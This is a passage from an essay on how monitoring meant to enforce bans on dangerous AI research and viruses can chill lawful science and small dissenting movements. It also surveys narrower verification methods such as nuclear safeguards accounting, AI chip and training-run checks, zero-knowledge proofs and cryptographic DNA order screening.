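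Most of the scientists assumed that the lobbying group had found them by searching the NIH's public database, so they deleted words to make themselves harder to find. Kempner then couldn't use the database to check whether funding for sex research had fallen. Inspectors enforcing a technology ban could have the same problem. If they searched for suspicious terms, honest researchers would learn to avoid those terms, and their searches would reveal less about both lawful and unlawful work.

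An older survey found much less self-censorship under a more general threat. In 1955, near the end of the McCarthy years, interviewers working for the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 American colleges. About 9 percent said they had recently toned down a piece of writing to avoid controversy. That is far below Kempner's 51 percent, but the surveys asked about different things, and someone who feared investigators in 1955 might not have confided in an interviewer. Most of the 2,451 had also never seen their own names on a list, so the difference is consistent with Penney's prediction that personal threats have more effect than general ones.

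### Rules that nobody wrote with researchers in mind

Scientists can comply with a rule more easily when they know it applies to them. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, describe planning a test of commercial websites that check users' ages. They wanted to see whether volunteers could fool the software with simple disguises and various identity cards. They designed the study to comply with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law, and made sure they never entered a system without permission.

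The trouble came instead from American laws against wire fraud and identity fraud. These laws restrict deception, and a researcher must give an age check false information to test it. Xiao and colleagues think the legal question is considerably harder than older advice for people studying online scams suggested. That advice suggested that researchers who don't intend to profit need not worry. The same uncertainty affects people who test AI systems with invented users or check whether an online platform discriminates.

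This is one team's experience, so it is not evidence of how many studies such laws have prevented. But it shows that a researcher can follow the rule she knows about and still be unsure about a related one, even if inspectors have shown no interest in her.

### Why unorthodox work may suffer most

The burden probably falls more heavily on unusual research. An official classifying a project will normally compare it with projects already classified. A standard study of a known virus has hundreds of precedents, but a new method may have none, so the official has to judge its dangers from the applicant's own description. The people who wrote the rule also had existing methods in mind, so its wording is more likely to be vague about new ones.

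Unusual projects also have fewer people to defend them. The scientists on the 2003 list had already won NIH grants, so the agency had a reason to stand by its decisions. Kempner points out that her study does not cover junior researchers or graduate students. Someone with a strange idea and no grant cannot count on a funding agency, or even on colleagues, to say the work is worth the trouble.

People with rare opinions seem to hold back more even when nobody is monitoring them. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, more conservative professors, a small minority in that field, reported more self-censorship on all ten controversial conclusions in the survey. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.35. These professors were reacting to their colleagues' opinions, so monitoring would add to the caution they already show.

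None of these studies compared unorthodox projects with conventional ones under the same inspectors, so the claim that monitoring harms unorthodox projects most is still an inference. The claim would be hard to test, because a researcher who drops an unorthodox idea early leaves no paper or grant application to count.

### A researcher at the boundary

Suppose a computer scientist finds a way to train a program to recognize tumours from 500 labelled scans, when existing methods need 5,000. Her country has joined the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which restricts major improvements in general training methods but not medical applications. Her training runs are probably too small to need permission, but her discovery could count as either a medical application or a general training method.

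If the method works because human bodies are roughly symmetrical, it is a medical application and she has nothing to worry about. If it would also work on text or computer code, it might let somebody build a more capable general model from the same data, which is what the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues say their restrictions narrowly target research that advances towards superintelligence, but she may not know whether hers does. The obvious way to find out is to try the method on text, but that could itself be restricted research.

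Some made-up numbers show how she might decide. Let a conventional imaging project be worth 6 to her and the new method 10. If she goes ahead and the authorities later decide that the method was restricted, she loses the benefit of the work and also suffers a penalty worth 60, because it ends her career. Let q be the probability that they would decide this. Going ahead without asking is then worth

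10(1 − q) − 60q,

which is better than the conventional project only if q is below 4/70, or about 6 percent. With q at 10 percent, going ahead is worth 3, so she chooses the conventional project. The work was 90 percent likely to be lawful, but nobody will see it.

Now let her ask for a binding ruling first, at a cost of c in time and trouble. If the answer is yes, she gets 10. If it is no, she falls back on the conventional project and gets 6. Asking is worthwhile when

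10(1 − q) + 6q − c > 6,

which simplifies to 4(1 − q) > c. With q at 10 percent, she will ask as long as the cost is below 3.6. If the method is so unusual that she puts q at 50 percent, she will ask only if the cost is below 2. The less familiar her idea, the quicker and cheaper a ruling has to be.

Besides waiting for a ruling, she has to describe the method to an official, which might put her on a list of people to interview. If the answer is no, she can't pretend she never had the idea. She might prefer to do what Kempner's scientists did and call her paper a study of chest scans, without suggesting that the method could work elsewhere. Doctors would still benefit, but other scientists and the inspectors would be less likely to notice the general idea.

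### Clear rules, advance rulings and money

A defender of the ban could reply that governments can prevent much of this loss, and the American pathogen rules provide some evidence for that. A laboratory can ask the CDC to exclude a weakened strain or a less poisonous version of a toxin from the rules, and a committee from several agencies reviews the evidence. *Review of Requests to Exclude Attenuated Strains of Select Agents*, by Smith, Gangadharam and colleagues, counted 79 requests from 2003 to 2017, of which the CDC approved 60, or 76 percent. The CDC publishes its approvals, so one laboratory's successful request helps others. In many cases a laboratory can appeal against a refusal. An exclusion is permanent unless someone alters the strain to make it dangerous again.

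A permanent ruling would be much more useful to the imaging researcher than one that applied only to this year's definition of restricted research, because the draft treaty lets officials change that definition later.

Universities made 80 percent of the requests, although they were about a third of the registered organizations. Evidently many academic scientists found the process worth using. But there were only 79 requests in 15 years, or about five a year. Smith and colleagues, who work for the CDC, do not report how long decisions took, how many scientists never applied, or whether research increased afterwards.

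The process also favours familiar cases. Thirteen of the 15 requests in 2017 concerned bacteria with the same mutation, and the CDC approved all 13. Without them, the overall approval rate would be 71 percent. Applicants have to supply evidence such as animal tests and published papers, and the most common reason for refusal was too little data. Requiring this evidence is sensible when the question is whether a plague strain can still kill people, but a new idea is unlikely to have published papers supporting it, and the imaging researcher might need to run a forbidden experiment to get her data.

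Under some of the pathogen rules, scientists don't need a ruling. They may keep up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin, a poison from castor beans, without registering, and the beans are exempt. An executive order of 2010 led the government to reserve its strictest security requirements for the most dangerous agents. An AI treaty could similarly exempt any method tested only on medical images, or any model below a stated size. Its drafters would have to accept that a few dangerous methods might be exempt at first.

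Computer scientists have also benefited from clearer law. American copyright law now has exemptions for security testing and encryption research, and in 2022 the Justice Department said it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law. According to Xiao and colleagues, many people in the field came to see little risk of criminal charges. Fraud law remained unclear, however, so a government that wants to reassure researchers has to clarify all the laws they might break.

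Clear wording may also reduce unfair suspicion. In 2024 the NIH's director acknowledged that government action over China had created a difficult climate for Asian American researchers. *Pandora's Box* reports that, in response, the head of the Asian American Scholar Forum said specific written policies help reduce racial bias. Other scientists were not convinced by the director's assurances.

Governments can also use funding to keep scientists in a monitored field. Research on anthrax and Ebola grew after 2002 despite the paperwork, most likely because of the extra funding. But the government was funding work on the listed pathogens because it wanted vaccines and treatments. Under a ban, it would have to fund related research that was still allowed, and do so generously. A quarter of the 82 scientists in Kempner's study said they had become more likely to seek money outside the NIH. Yet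 all but eight had already applied to the NIH again, and they explained that only federal grants could support large projects.

The government might help the imaging researcher most by paying for the experiment she is afraid to run. It could fund a secure laboratory where officials tested new methods on text and code, told the inventor the result, and let her publish if the method worked only on scans. This would reduce both the burden of asking and her uncertainty about the answer. But she would have to give an unpublished idea to officials who might decide to keep it secret.

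## How monitoring affects movements that begin as small minorities

The biology student can write an essay against the ban on twelve viruses by herself, but she needs other people to start a campaign. If monitoring frightens her out of writing, the public loses one essay. A campaign can lose more people than monitoring frightens, because people who aren't bothered by monitoring may still stay away from her first meeting if few others attend. Daymude and colleagues left this kind of influence between people out of their model of dissent, so the model can't show how a movement fails.

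### How one missing person can stop a protest

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how much can depend on one person. The model assigns each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before she joins. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and other choices, and the same arithmetic applies to a lawful protest.

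Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will protest once a certain number of others are protesting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting. If the person with threshold 1 were slightly more cautious and had a threshold of 2, the first person would still protest, but nobody would join. A newspaper would report a mass protest in the first case and a lone protester in the second, although the other 99 people are the same in both.

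The loss depends on who becomes more cautious, as the table shows for the same crowd.

| Change in the crowd | People who protest |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| The person with threshold 90 moves to 91 | 90 |
| The person with threshold 50 moves to 51 | 50 |
| The person with threshold 1 moves to 2 | 1 |
| Everyone's threshold rises by 1 | 0 |

Real thresholds would not be so evenly spaced, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve. Let F(x) be the percentage of people whose threshold is x percent of the crowd or lower. If r percent are protesting now, F(r) percent will protest at the next step, and the protest stops growing when F(r) = r. With an average threshold of 25 percent, the share of the crowd that ends up protesting jumps from about 6 percent to nearly everyone when the standard deviation, a measure of how much thresholds vary, rises past about 12.2.

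A small increase in fear can push a crowd back across such a point. Under the formula, if thresholds average 25 percent with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, nearly everyone joins the protest. If fear raises every threshold by two percentage points, the protest stops growing at about 4 percent of the crowd.

Monitoring could also reduce the protection people get from being in a large crowd. Granovetter assumes that joining gets less risky as a crowd grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one person. Facial recognition cameras weaken this protection because they can identify people in a crowd of 10,000 as well as in a group of ten. Even if the police didn't have time to arrest everyone there, they could visit people at home later.

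Friendships also affect who joins. In another of Granovetter's examples, 48 of 100 people are taking part, and a woman will join once half the crowd has. She knows 20 people in the crowd, of whom 15 have joined, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. She perceives 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. If surveillance had led her to drop those friends, she would see 48 percent and stay out. But friendships can also hold people back, because some friends will not have joined. When Granovetter's colleague simulated friendships in the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, the most common result was that only one person protested.

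Large crowds are less fragile if people are a little unpredictable. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated 100 crowds of 100 people at Granovetter's critical point. When everyone followed their thresholds strictly, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people sometimes joined before reaching their threshold or held back after reaching it, with an average error rate of about 3 percent, all the crowds reached full participation within about 25 steps. This happened because somebody eventually joined early and filled the gap.

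Groups of ten gained much less from these errors, and their outcomes stayed hard to predict. A new movement is closer in size to ten people than to a thousand, so losing one cautious member would hurt it more than it would hurt an established movement. People in the simulation could also join on impulse and drop out without consequences. Bostrom's freedom tag would record somebody who went to even one meeting on impulse, so fewer people might go.

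### Agreement that nobody can see

People in Granovetter's square can see who is protesting, but not who would like to. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) examines what happens when many people want to protest but keep quiet. Kuran uses the term preference falsification for cases where social or political pressure leads people to publicly state views they do not hold.

In Kuran's model, people weigh what others will think of them against the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. A public position brings more rewards when more people share it. In one of his examples, a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, completely favours the opposition, but nobody says so because each would be alone. If people came to believe that the opposition had more than 15 percent support, its strongest sympathizers would speak, milder ones would follow their example, and eventually everyone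 would publicly support it.

Suppose 30 of the 100 biologists at the student's university think the list of banned viruses is too long, and each would say so if ten others already had. If none of them has spoken, the department appears to support the list unanimously, and all 30 stay quiet. The student might conclude that she is the only one who disagrees. Monitoring can silence all 30 by keeping just the first ten from speaking.

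Bostrom limits monitoring to acts that more than 99 percent of people strongly disapprove of. Hidden disagreement is a problem for this limit too, because officials can count only the disapproval that people express. Almost everybody really objects to destroying cities, but some people might privately doubt that one of the twelve viruses is dangerous. If monitoring kept them quiet, officials could cite the public's apparent agreement to justify the monitoring.

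A secret ballot avoids this because nobody has to go first. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran lists Brexit and Donald Trump's election among the surprises that preference falsification helps to explain. A government could learn far more from regular secret votes on its ban than from public debate. But voters would have to take off their freedom tags in the polling booth, and Bostrom's version permits that only where other sensors cover the room.

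The same concealment makes revolts hard to predict, even for governments with large intelligence services. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Despite his brutal secret police, the Shah still thought in June 1978 that the demonstrators belonged to a fanatical fringe. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates that spring that the Shah would survive. People had hidden their opposition from the government, from foreign observers and from one another, so nobody knew how little it would take to bring them into the streets.

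A system that recorded private conversations might have given the Shah more information, at least until people grew careful in private too, but it would not have informed the public. With such a system, officials could learn that the 30 biologists agreed before the biologists knew it themselves, and could transfer or question a few of them while each still believed she was alone in her view.

Kuran's theory is difficult to test because researchers can't directly observe what people privately think. People may stay silent about a ban because they are afraid to oppose it or because they support it. The theory gives officials a reason to distrust apparent agreement, but they can't use it to determine how much opposition is hidden.

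### Whether reform needs people to break the law

Thresholds and hidden opinions could hold back a movement that only wanted to talk. Two writers on computer security argue that talk is often not enough, and that reform may require people to break a law before the majority changes its mind about it.

In *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, Moxie Marlinspike (2013) notes that Minnesota legalized same-sex marriage in 2013 but had laws against sodomy until 2001. He asks how voters could have decided to permit same-sex marriage if the police had caught every offender since the 1850s and nobody had ever seen a same-sex relationship. He asks the same about cannabis, which Colorado and Washington had just legalized. In his view, experience changes what people want in a way that discussion cannot, so a right to free speech does not make up for perfect enforcement.

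*How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (Schneier, 2018) describes how forbidden behaviour can become legal over time. A few people try it in private and decide that it does no harm. They find others like themselves and form a counterculture, then a political movement. The majority comes to tolerate the behaviour and then legalizes it. Schneier thinks that gay rights eventually succeeded because people were open about their lives, but that they needed privacy in the early years to meet and organize.

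He also argues that Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, might still be in force if the government had had modern surveillance. The police would have found the illegal bars, and people would have been less willing to discuss repeal. This example is weaker than the others because Americans had drunk legally until 1920, so they did not need illegal bars to know what life with alcohol was like.

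The history of cannabis also fits Schneier's argument less neatly than he suggests. A reader who commented on his essay pointed out that Colorado legalized the drug after more than a decade of expanded surveillance following the September 2001 attacks. The authorities had other priorities, so greater surveillance powers did not lead to better enforcement of every law. Schneier could reply that this surveillance was far from total, and that the legalization movement was decades old by then.

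People can sometimes learn about a banned behaviour from places where it is legal. Once one state permits cannabis, voters in another can look at the results without breaking any law. This is a good reason to doubt that every reform needs lawbreakers at home, but people could learn little this way under a worldwide ban.

Imperfect enforcement also has victims, because it protects drunk drivers and violent husbands as well as gay couples. Schneier accepts that nobody yet knows which of today's illegal acts will later be accepted. So the argument doesn't justify leaving any particular law unenforced, but it does show that perfect enforcement of all laws would do harm that voters might never notice, since they would not see the reforms that failed to happen.

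### What a narrow system would leave alone

It would be reckless to apply this argument to a technology of mass destruction. Someone who smokes cannabis to find out whether it is harmful mostly risks her own health, while someone who makes a banned virus to prove that it is harmless could kill millions of people if she is wrong. A government has good reason to want perfect enforcement of the ban itself. The danger Schneier and Marlinspike describe comes from using the same equipment to enforce other laws.

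A system that could detect only weapons-level acts would leave those laws as hard to enforce as they are now. A company that screens DNA orders for twelve viruses can't tell whether a customer smokes cannabis or who she lives with, and the IAEA can't learn these things from its seals on uranium containers. Such systems would have made no difference to gay Americans if they had existed in 1950.

A freedom tag would record its wearer's cannabis use, relationships and conversations about changing the law. Once everyone wore one, enforcing another law would require only new software and some extra officers, and governments would no longer have to decide whether a minor offence was worth the effort of looking for it. Moxie Marlinspike describes an earlier reduction in the effort surveillance takes. Following a suspect used to occupy at least one officer, but in 2008 the phone company Sprint received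 so many police requests for customers' locations that it automated its replies.

Easy enforcement would also let officials choose their targets. Marlinspike notes that American federal criminal law fills about 27,000 pages, with perhaps 10,000 further regulations, and that even owning a lobster below a certain size can be a crime. If the authorities had a record of everything, they could find an offence by almost anyone. They could leave a protest alone and prosecute its organizer for a minor, unrelated offence. In Granovetter's square, they could stop a protest from spreading by deterring only the person with threshold 1.

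A third design would record everything but use software that searched only for weapons. Cannabis smokers would be safe under it for as long as officials left the software unchanged. People planning to break a minor law for years would have to trust officials not to change it during that time, and it is unclear whether they would.

### Civil rights groups under surveillance

Governments have used national security to justify watching lawful movements before. Much of the American evidence is in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of the Church Committee, a US Senate inquiry chaired by Frank Church. From 1955 to 1975 the FBI carried out 740,000 investigations of "subversive matters" and 190,000 of "extremist matters", or about 46,500 a year combined. Its targets included Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the National Association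 for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the women's liberation movement, opponents of the Vietnam War and conservative Christian groups.

The Church Committee found that intelligence agencies had at times broken the law and violated citizens' constitutional rights. Officials often failed to consider whether a programme was legal, and sometimes deliberately ignored the question because they believed national security put them above the law. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* that the FBI was investigating too many people and that its investigations were too broad.

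The FBI watched domestic groups and, under a programme called COINTELPRO, secretly tried to disrupt them. The Church Committee's staff report *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists three purposes for the programme: protecting national security, preventing violence, and maintaining the existing social and political order. A government could give the first two as reasons for a technology ban, but the third would make almost any new movement a target, even a peaceful one.

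These reports are strong evidence of what the FBI did, but they don't show how many people stayed away from civil rights groups because of it. A court case from Alabama provides better evidence of this effect. In 1956 the state tried to stop the NAACP from operating there, and a judge ordered the organization to hand over its members' names. It refused, and the judge fined it US$100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP. The organization had shown that when its members' names became public in the past, some lost their jobs or faced threats of violence, and the Court accepted that disclosure would probably drive members away and discourage others from joining.

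Most people who took such reprisals were employers and neighbours, not officials. A list can therefore harm a movement even if the government never uses it, as long as members fear a leak. A freedom tag would in effect create a membership list for every organization in the country.

The NAACP was nearly fifty years old when it won *NAACP v. Alabama*, and it had evidence that its members had already suffered. The people who sued the Army over surveillance in *Laird v. Tatum* had no such evidence and lost. New movements will often be in their position, because a group that failed when nobody came to its second meeting has no injured members and no lawyer.

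In *The Impacts of State Surveillance on Political Assembly and Association* (2008), Amory Starr, Luis Fernandez and colleagues interviewed American activists whose groups had experienced surveillance. The activists described losing members, distrusting newcomers and spending time on security that they would otherwise have spent on campaigning. For *Mapping Muslims* (2013), civil liberties groups interviewed dozens of Muslims in New York after the press revealed that the city's police had sent informers into mosques and student associations. Some said they avoided political conversation, and some said they had become suspicious of people they didn't know at their mosque.

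Suspicion of newcomers is especially harmful to a small movement, which can grow only by admitting them. The evidence is limited because both projects concentrated on people who had reason to feel watched, and neither could measure how many others carried on as before. However, Murray, Fussey and colleagues heard similar accounts of broken trust in Uganda and Zimbabwe, so the pattern is not unique to the United States.

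### Movements that grew anyway

Many of the movements the FBI watched succeeded despite the surveillance. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965, while the FBI was investigating King and his organization. Opposition to the Vietnam War also grew throughout the years the FBI watched it.

Repression sometimes helps a movement find supporters. When Alabama shut down the NAACP in 1956, the minister Fred Shuttlesworth and others founded a new organization in Birmingham within days. In 1963 it invited King to the city. The police turned dogs and fire hoses on young demonstrators, and the photographs won the movement sympathy across the country. Kempner found a milder version of this reaction among sex researchers, some of whom were proud to be on a hostile list.

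Granovetter's model can account for both fear and anger. In the crowd where one person protests and nobody follows, two people have a threshold of 2. If the police mistreat the protester and outrage lowers one of those thresholds to 1, all 100 people will join. A small increase in either fear or anger can determine whether the whole crowd protests, and officials may not know which one their actions will cause.

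Surveillance probably causes less anger than open violence, though, because nobody can photograph a person's decision to stay at home the way they can photograph a police dog. The public learned of COINTELPRO only in 1971, after burglars stole files from an FBI office and sent them to newspapers. People who don't know about surveillance can't be outraged or chilled by it, so a secret programme weakens a movement mainly through what officials do with the information. The public would know about the freedom tag from the start, but if most people had accepted it as protection against mass murder, they might not be outraged when it recorded a meeting.

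The list of movements that grew under surveillance is also a misleading sample, because historians write about movements that became large enough to notice, and one that ended after two meetings leaves few records. The civil rights movement could rely on Black churches, where people already knew and trusted each other, and on conversations that the FBI could not record. Its success shows that a determined movement with such resources can survive partial surveillance, but it is much weaker evidence about a group of strangers under a system that records nearly everything.

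### People who oppose the ban itself

During the campaign for gay marriage, couples could show by living together that they harmed nobody. The student's campaign against the ban can't make a banned virus to prove that the list is too long, and a government should not let it. The campaign's members have to persuade people by reading, writing and meeting, which monitoring tends to discourage.

They would also resemble the people inspectors were looking for. Most people who know enough to criticize the list also know how to make the viruses. They would read about the same subjects as an attacker, distrust the same officials and perhaps want to talk in private. A campaign to lift the ban on superintelligence would likewise recruit from the researchers whom Scher and colleagues want governments to track. Their draft treaty forbids states from encouraging banned research, and a group that called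 such research safe and valuable might wonder whether that came close to encouragement.

Inspectors would have reason to watch these groups. Suppose a country of 10 million people contains ten plotters, and five of them join a lawful campaign with 10,000 members. One in 2,000 members is a plotter, compared with about one in 2 million people outside the campaign. Members are therefore about a thousand times as likely as non-members to be plotters, yet 9,995 of the 10,000 are innocent.

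Suppose a campaign has 10,000 members, five of whom are plotters. If inspectors question members at work or stop them at airports, many of the innocent ones will leave, perhaps starting with those who have families or jobs to protect. If nine in ten of the innocent members leave and all five plotters stay, the campaign shrinks to about 1,000 members and the share of plotters rises from one in 2,000 to one in 200. Inspectors who looked only at that share would think they had been right to watch the campaign and had good reason to watch it more closely, even though no member had become more dangerous.

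## Ways to watch only dangerous materials, machines and requests

If governments could enforce a ban mostly by checking materials and machines instead of following people, critics like the biology student would have little reason to leave their campaign. Nuclear inspectors already work roughly this way, and engineers have built or proposed similar systems for AI chips, DNA orders and questions to AI models. These systems range from collecting very little information about innocent people to collecting a great deal.

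### Counting nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards begin with bookkeeping. A plant that processes uranium or plutonium tells the IAEA how much it held at the start of a period, how much arrived, how much left, and how much it holds at the end. Inspectors take their own measurements and calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement is slightly off. An older article in Nuclear Engineering International gives an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1 percent for laboratory analysis of a sample and 1 to 10 percent for instruments that measure material without sampling it.

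Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a gap deserves an alarm. Suppose the measurement errors at an honest plant have a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever more than 1.64 kilograms seems to be missing, the plant will set one off in about 5 percent of periods. The agency's glossary of safeguards terms recommends a false alarm rate of 5 percent or less. The agency's advisers first proposed such figures in 1977. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the advisers meant the figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

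A 5 percent false positive rate is 50 times the 0.1 percent rate at which software screening everyone in the world would flag 8 million innocent people. It does much less harm here because the alarm concerns records of material. Inspectors can measure again and look for a faulty scale or material stuck in a pipe, without asking anyone to explain what they were reading.

Accounting isn't precise enough for some large plants, where the errors are bigger, so inspectors also use seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. According to the IAEA, the cameras mostly take still pictures, and software picks out the ones that show movement for an inspector to review. Separate sensors detect radiation. The people in the pictures are nuclear plant workers, who know the cameras are there.

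The agency is automating more of this work. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes image-recognition software that the agency has authorized at seven facilities in Canada, and laser curtains that detect anyone entering a storage area. It also reports that the agency's field equipment was available more than 99.9 percent of the time, which measures how rarely the equipment failed, not how often it raised false alarms.

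These methods cover a whole industry with modest resources. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and received data remotely from 165 facilities. In 2025 it made almost 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a report by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad on the agency's annual statement. The equipment in its safeguards register cost about €259 million in total. By comparison, Bostrom's freedom tags would have cost about US$1.08 trillion a year in 2019.

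The agency also concentrates on the most dangerous material. It estimates how long each route to a bomb would take in each country, and inspects the shortest routes most often. If a state diverts one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, the agency aims to detect it within one month (IAEA, 2025).

### What nuclear inspectors cannot see

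Seals and cameras work only at sites that inspectors know about. To look for secret ones, the agency buys satellite images, tests dust for traces of nuclear material, studies trade records, and uses software to collect open-source information for its analysts to check. This search is much broader than checking a declared stock of uranium. An engineer who publishes a paper on centrifuges or imports an unusual pump could attract an analyst's attention without handling uranium.

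Establishing that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activity also takes much longer than checking what its government has declared. For 2025 the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). In another 63 states that accept its broader inspections, it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material or activity. The unfinished evaluations are not evidence of wrongdoing in those states.

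Inspections also depend on access. By June 2026, Iran had kept inspectors out of its most sensitive sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan for a year, according to a joint statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The head of the IAEA (2026) told its board that the agency had stopped all field verification in Iran in February because of the military conflict, and had then resumed it only at the Bushehr power plant. The agency could no longer verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In reply to an earlier request, Iran had said that attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards legally untenable, according to another IAEA report (2026).

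Remote equipment can help for a while. In Ukraine, cameras, seals and sensors have preserved the record at places inspectors could not easily reach. But the agency could not draw its broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, because the war prevented it from verifying some declared material.

### Measuring what AI chips do

Monitoring of AI computing could follow the nuclear pattern, with chips in place of uranium. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a simple version in which governments report the number and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, leaving the rules for independent inspections to later negotiations. Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors check what registered chips are doing, starting with whether they are training a new model or running an existing one.

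A power meter, which shows when chips are busy, and a network monitor, which shows how much data they exchange, could help to answer that question. During training, thousands of chips must share their results constantly, whereas many small groups of chips can answer users' questions almost independently. An inspector who looked only at the amount of traffic would learn when the owner was busy and perhaps how well business was going, but not what anybody typed.

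However, the measurements are ambiguous. Running a very large existing model may also require many chips to work together, and a weather simulation can use as much power as AI training. An inspector with an unclear reading would want more evidence.

An inspector could check a developer's training log by rerunning part of the work. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals during training and lodge a digital fingerprint of each, so that any copy altered later would no longer match its fingerprint. The inspector would then choose a stretch of training at random, repeat it with the declared code and data, and see whether it led to the next saved copy. If 5 percent of the stretches in a log were false, checking 60 of them would give her about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. She would not have to repeat the whole run, which could have cost millions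 of dollars.

An honest developer might still fail the check. Computer chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and these small differences can grow over many steps. An inspector who allows too little for them will accuse people who did exactly what they declared. Nobody knows the false alarm rate for an AI treaty, because no such treaty exists.

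Rerunning also exposes the developer's code, model and data, which may include medical records. One proposed solution is a sealed computer that both governments have examined. It would take in the developer's files, report only whether the results matched, and then erase everything.

Some parts of such a system are already in use. Data centres have power meters and network monitors. Nvidia's recent AI chips can produce signed reports about the software that controls them, and in December 2025 the company announced optional software that lets owners track where their chips are. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These measures rely on the cooperation or honesty of owners and developers. Rerunning the training of the largest models under international inspection, on a computer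 that rival governments trust, is still a research proposal.

### Proof without disclosure

A developer might be able to avoid showing the model to anyone, or even loading it onto a sealed computer, by using a zero-knowledge proof, a method of convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose the biology student has a red test tube and a green one that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince a colour-blind inspector that their colours differ. The inspector holds one in each hand, puts both behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then brings them out and asks whether he swapped them. The student can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and will be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers the inspector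 can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which tube is red.

For AI, a developer might prove that it trained a model with the declared program and stayed below the permitted amount of computation. The developer would file a fingerprint of the model and data, and software would generate a proof that the training had followed the rules. The inspector could check the proof in seconds without seeing the model or the data. Miotti's preamble supports research into privacy-preserving methods like this.

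Producing the proof currently takes far too long for large models. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues described Kaizen, a system for proving that a neural network was trained correctly. It needed about 15 minutes for each training step on a network with 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, one step for a network with 100 billion would take about 104 days on the same equipment, and training takes many thousands of steps. Proving that a model gave a particular answer is easier. Another 2024 system, zkLLM, did it in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters.

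Even a fast proof would cover only the computation the developer declared. It could show that one training run stayed within the limit, but not that the developer had no other chips running. Inspectors would still have to count chips, so the proof could replace the most intrusive part of an inspection but not the register. As Miotti's draft acknowledges, dangerous models will need less computation over time, which will make a register less useful.

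### Screening DNA orders

The ban on twelve viruses would probably rely on the companies that make DNA to order. A customer sends the sequence she wants, and the company compares it with sequences from known dangerous organisms before making the DNA. If it matches, staff check who she is and whether she has a legitimate reason to order it.

In ordinary screening, the customer's DNA sequence may go to an outside service, which is a problem if the sequence is a trade secret. The list of dangerous sequences can also be sensitive, because it may draw attention to a threat that few people know about. SecureDNA, a free system whose developers described it in a 2024 paper, uses cryptography to hide both. It compares overlapping 30-letter pieces of the order with the list, without sending the order to the screening servers in readable form.

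In rough outline, software turns each piece of DNA into a number, h, and raises it to a random power, r, that it does not share. It sends the result to several servers, which together raise it to a secret power, k, though no server holds the whole of k. The software then takes the rth root, which leaves hᵏ. The hazard list contains numbers that the servers also raised to the power k, so the system can look for a match.

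For example, let h be 3, r be 2 and k be 5. The software sends 3², or 9. The servers return 9⁵, or 59,049. The software takes the square root and gets 243, which is 3⁵. The servers never receive the 3. Anyone could work backwards from numbers this small, so the real system uses very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that nobody knows a practical way to reverse.

Two parties compare secrets and learn only whether they match. This differs from a zero-knowledge proof because the student isn't proving anything. The cryptography hides the order only from the screening service. The company that makes the DNA has to know the sequence, and it knows the customer's name and address.

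Harmless DNA should almost never match the hazard list by chance. There are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences of 30 letters, so if the list contained a billion of them, a random 30-letter sequence would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching. SecureDNA's developers tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. If those letters had been random, the expected number of accidental matches with such a list would have been about 0.06.

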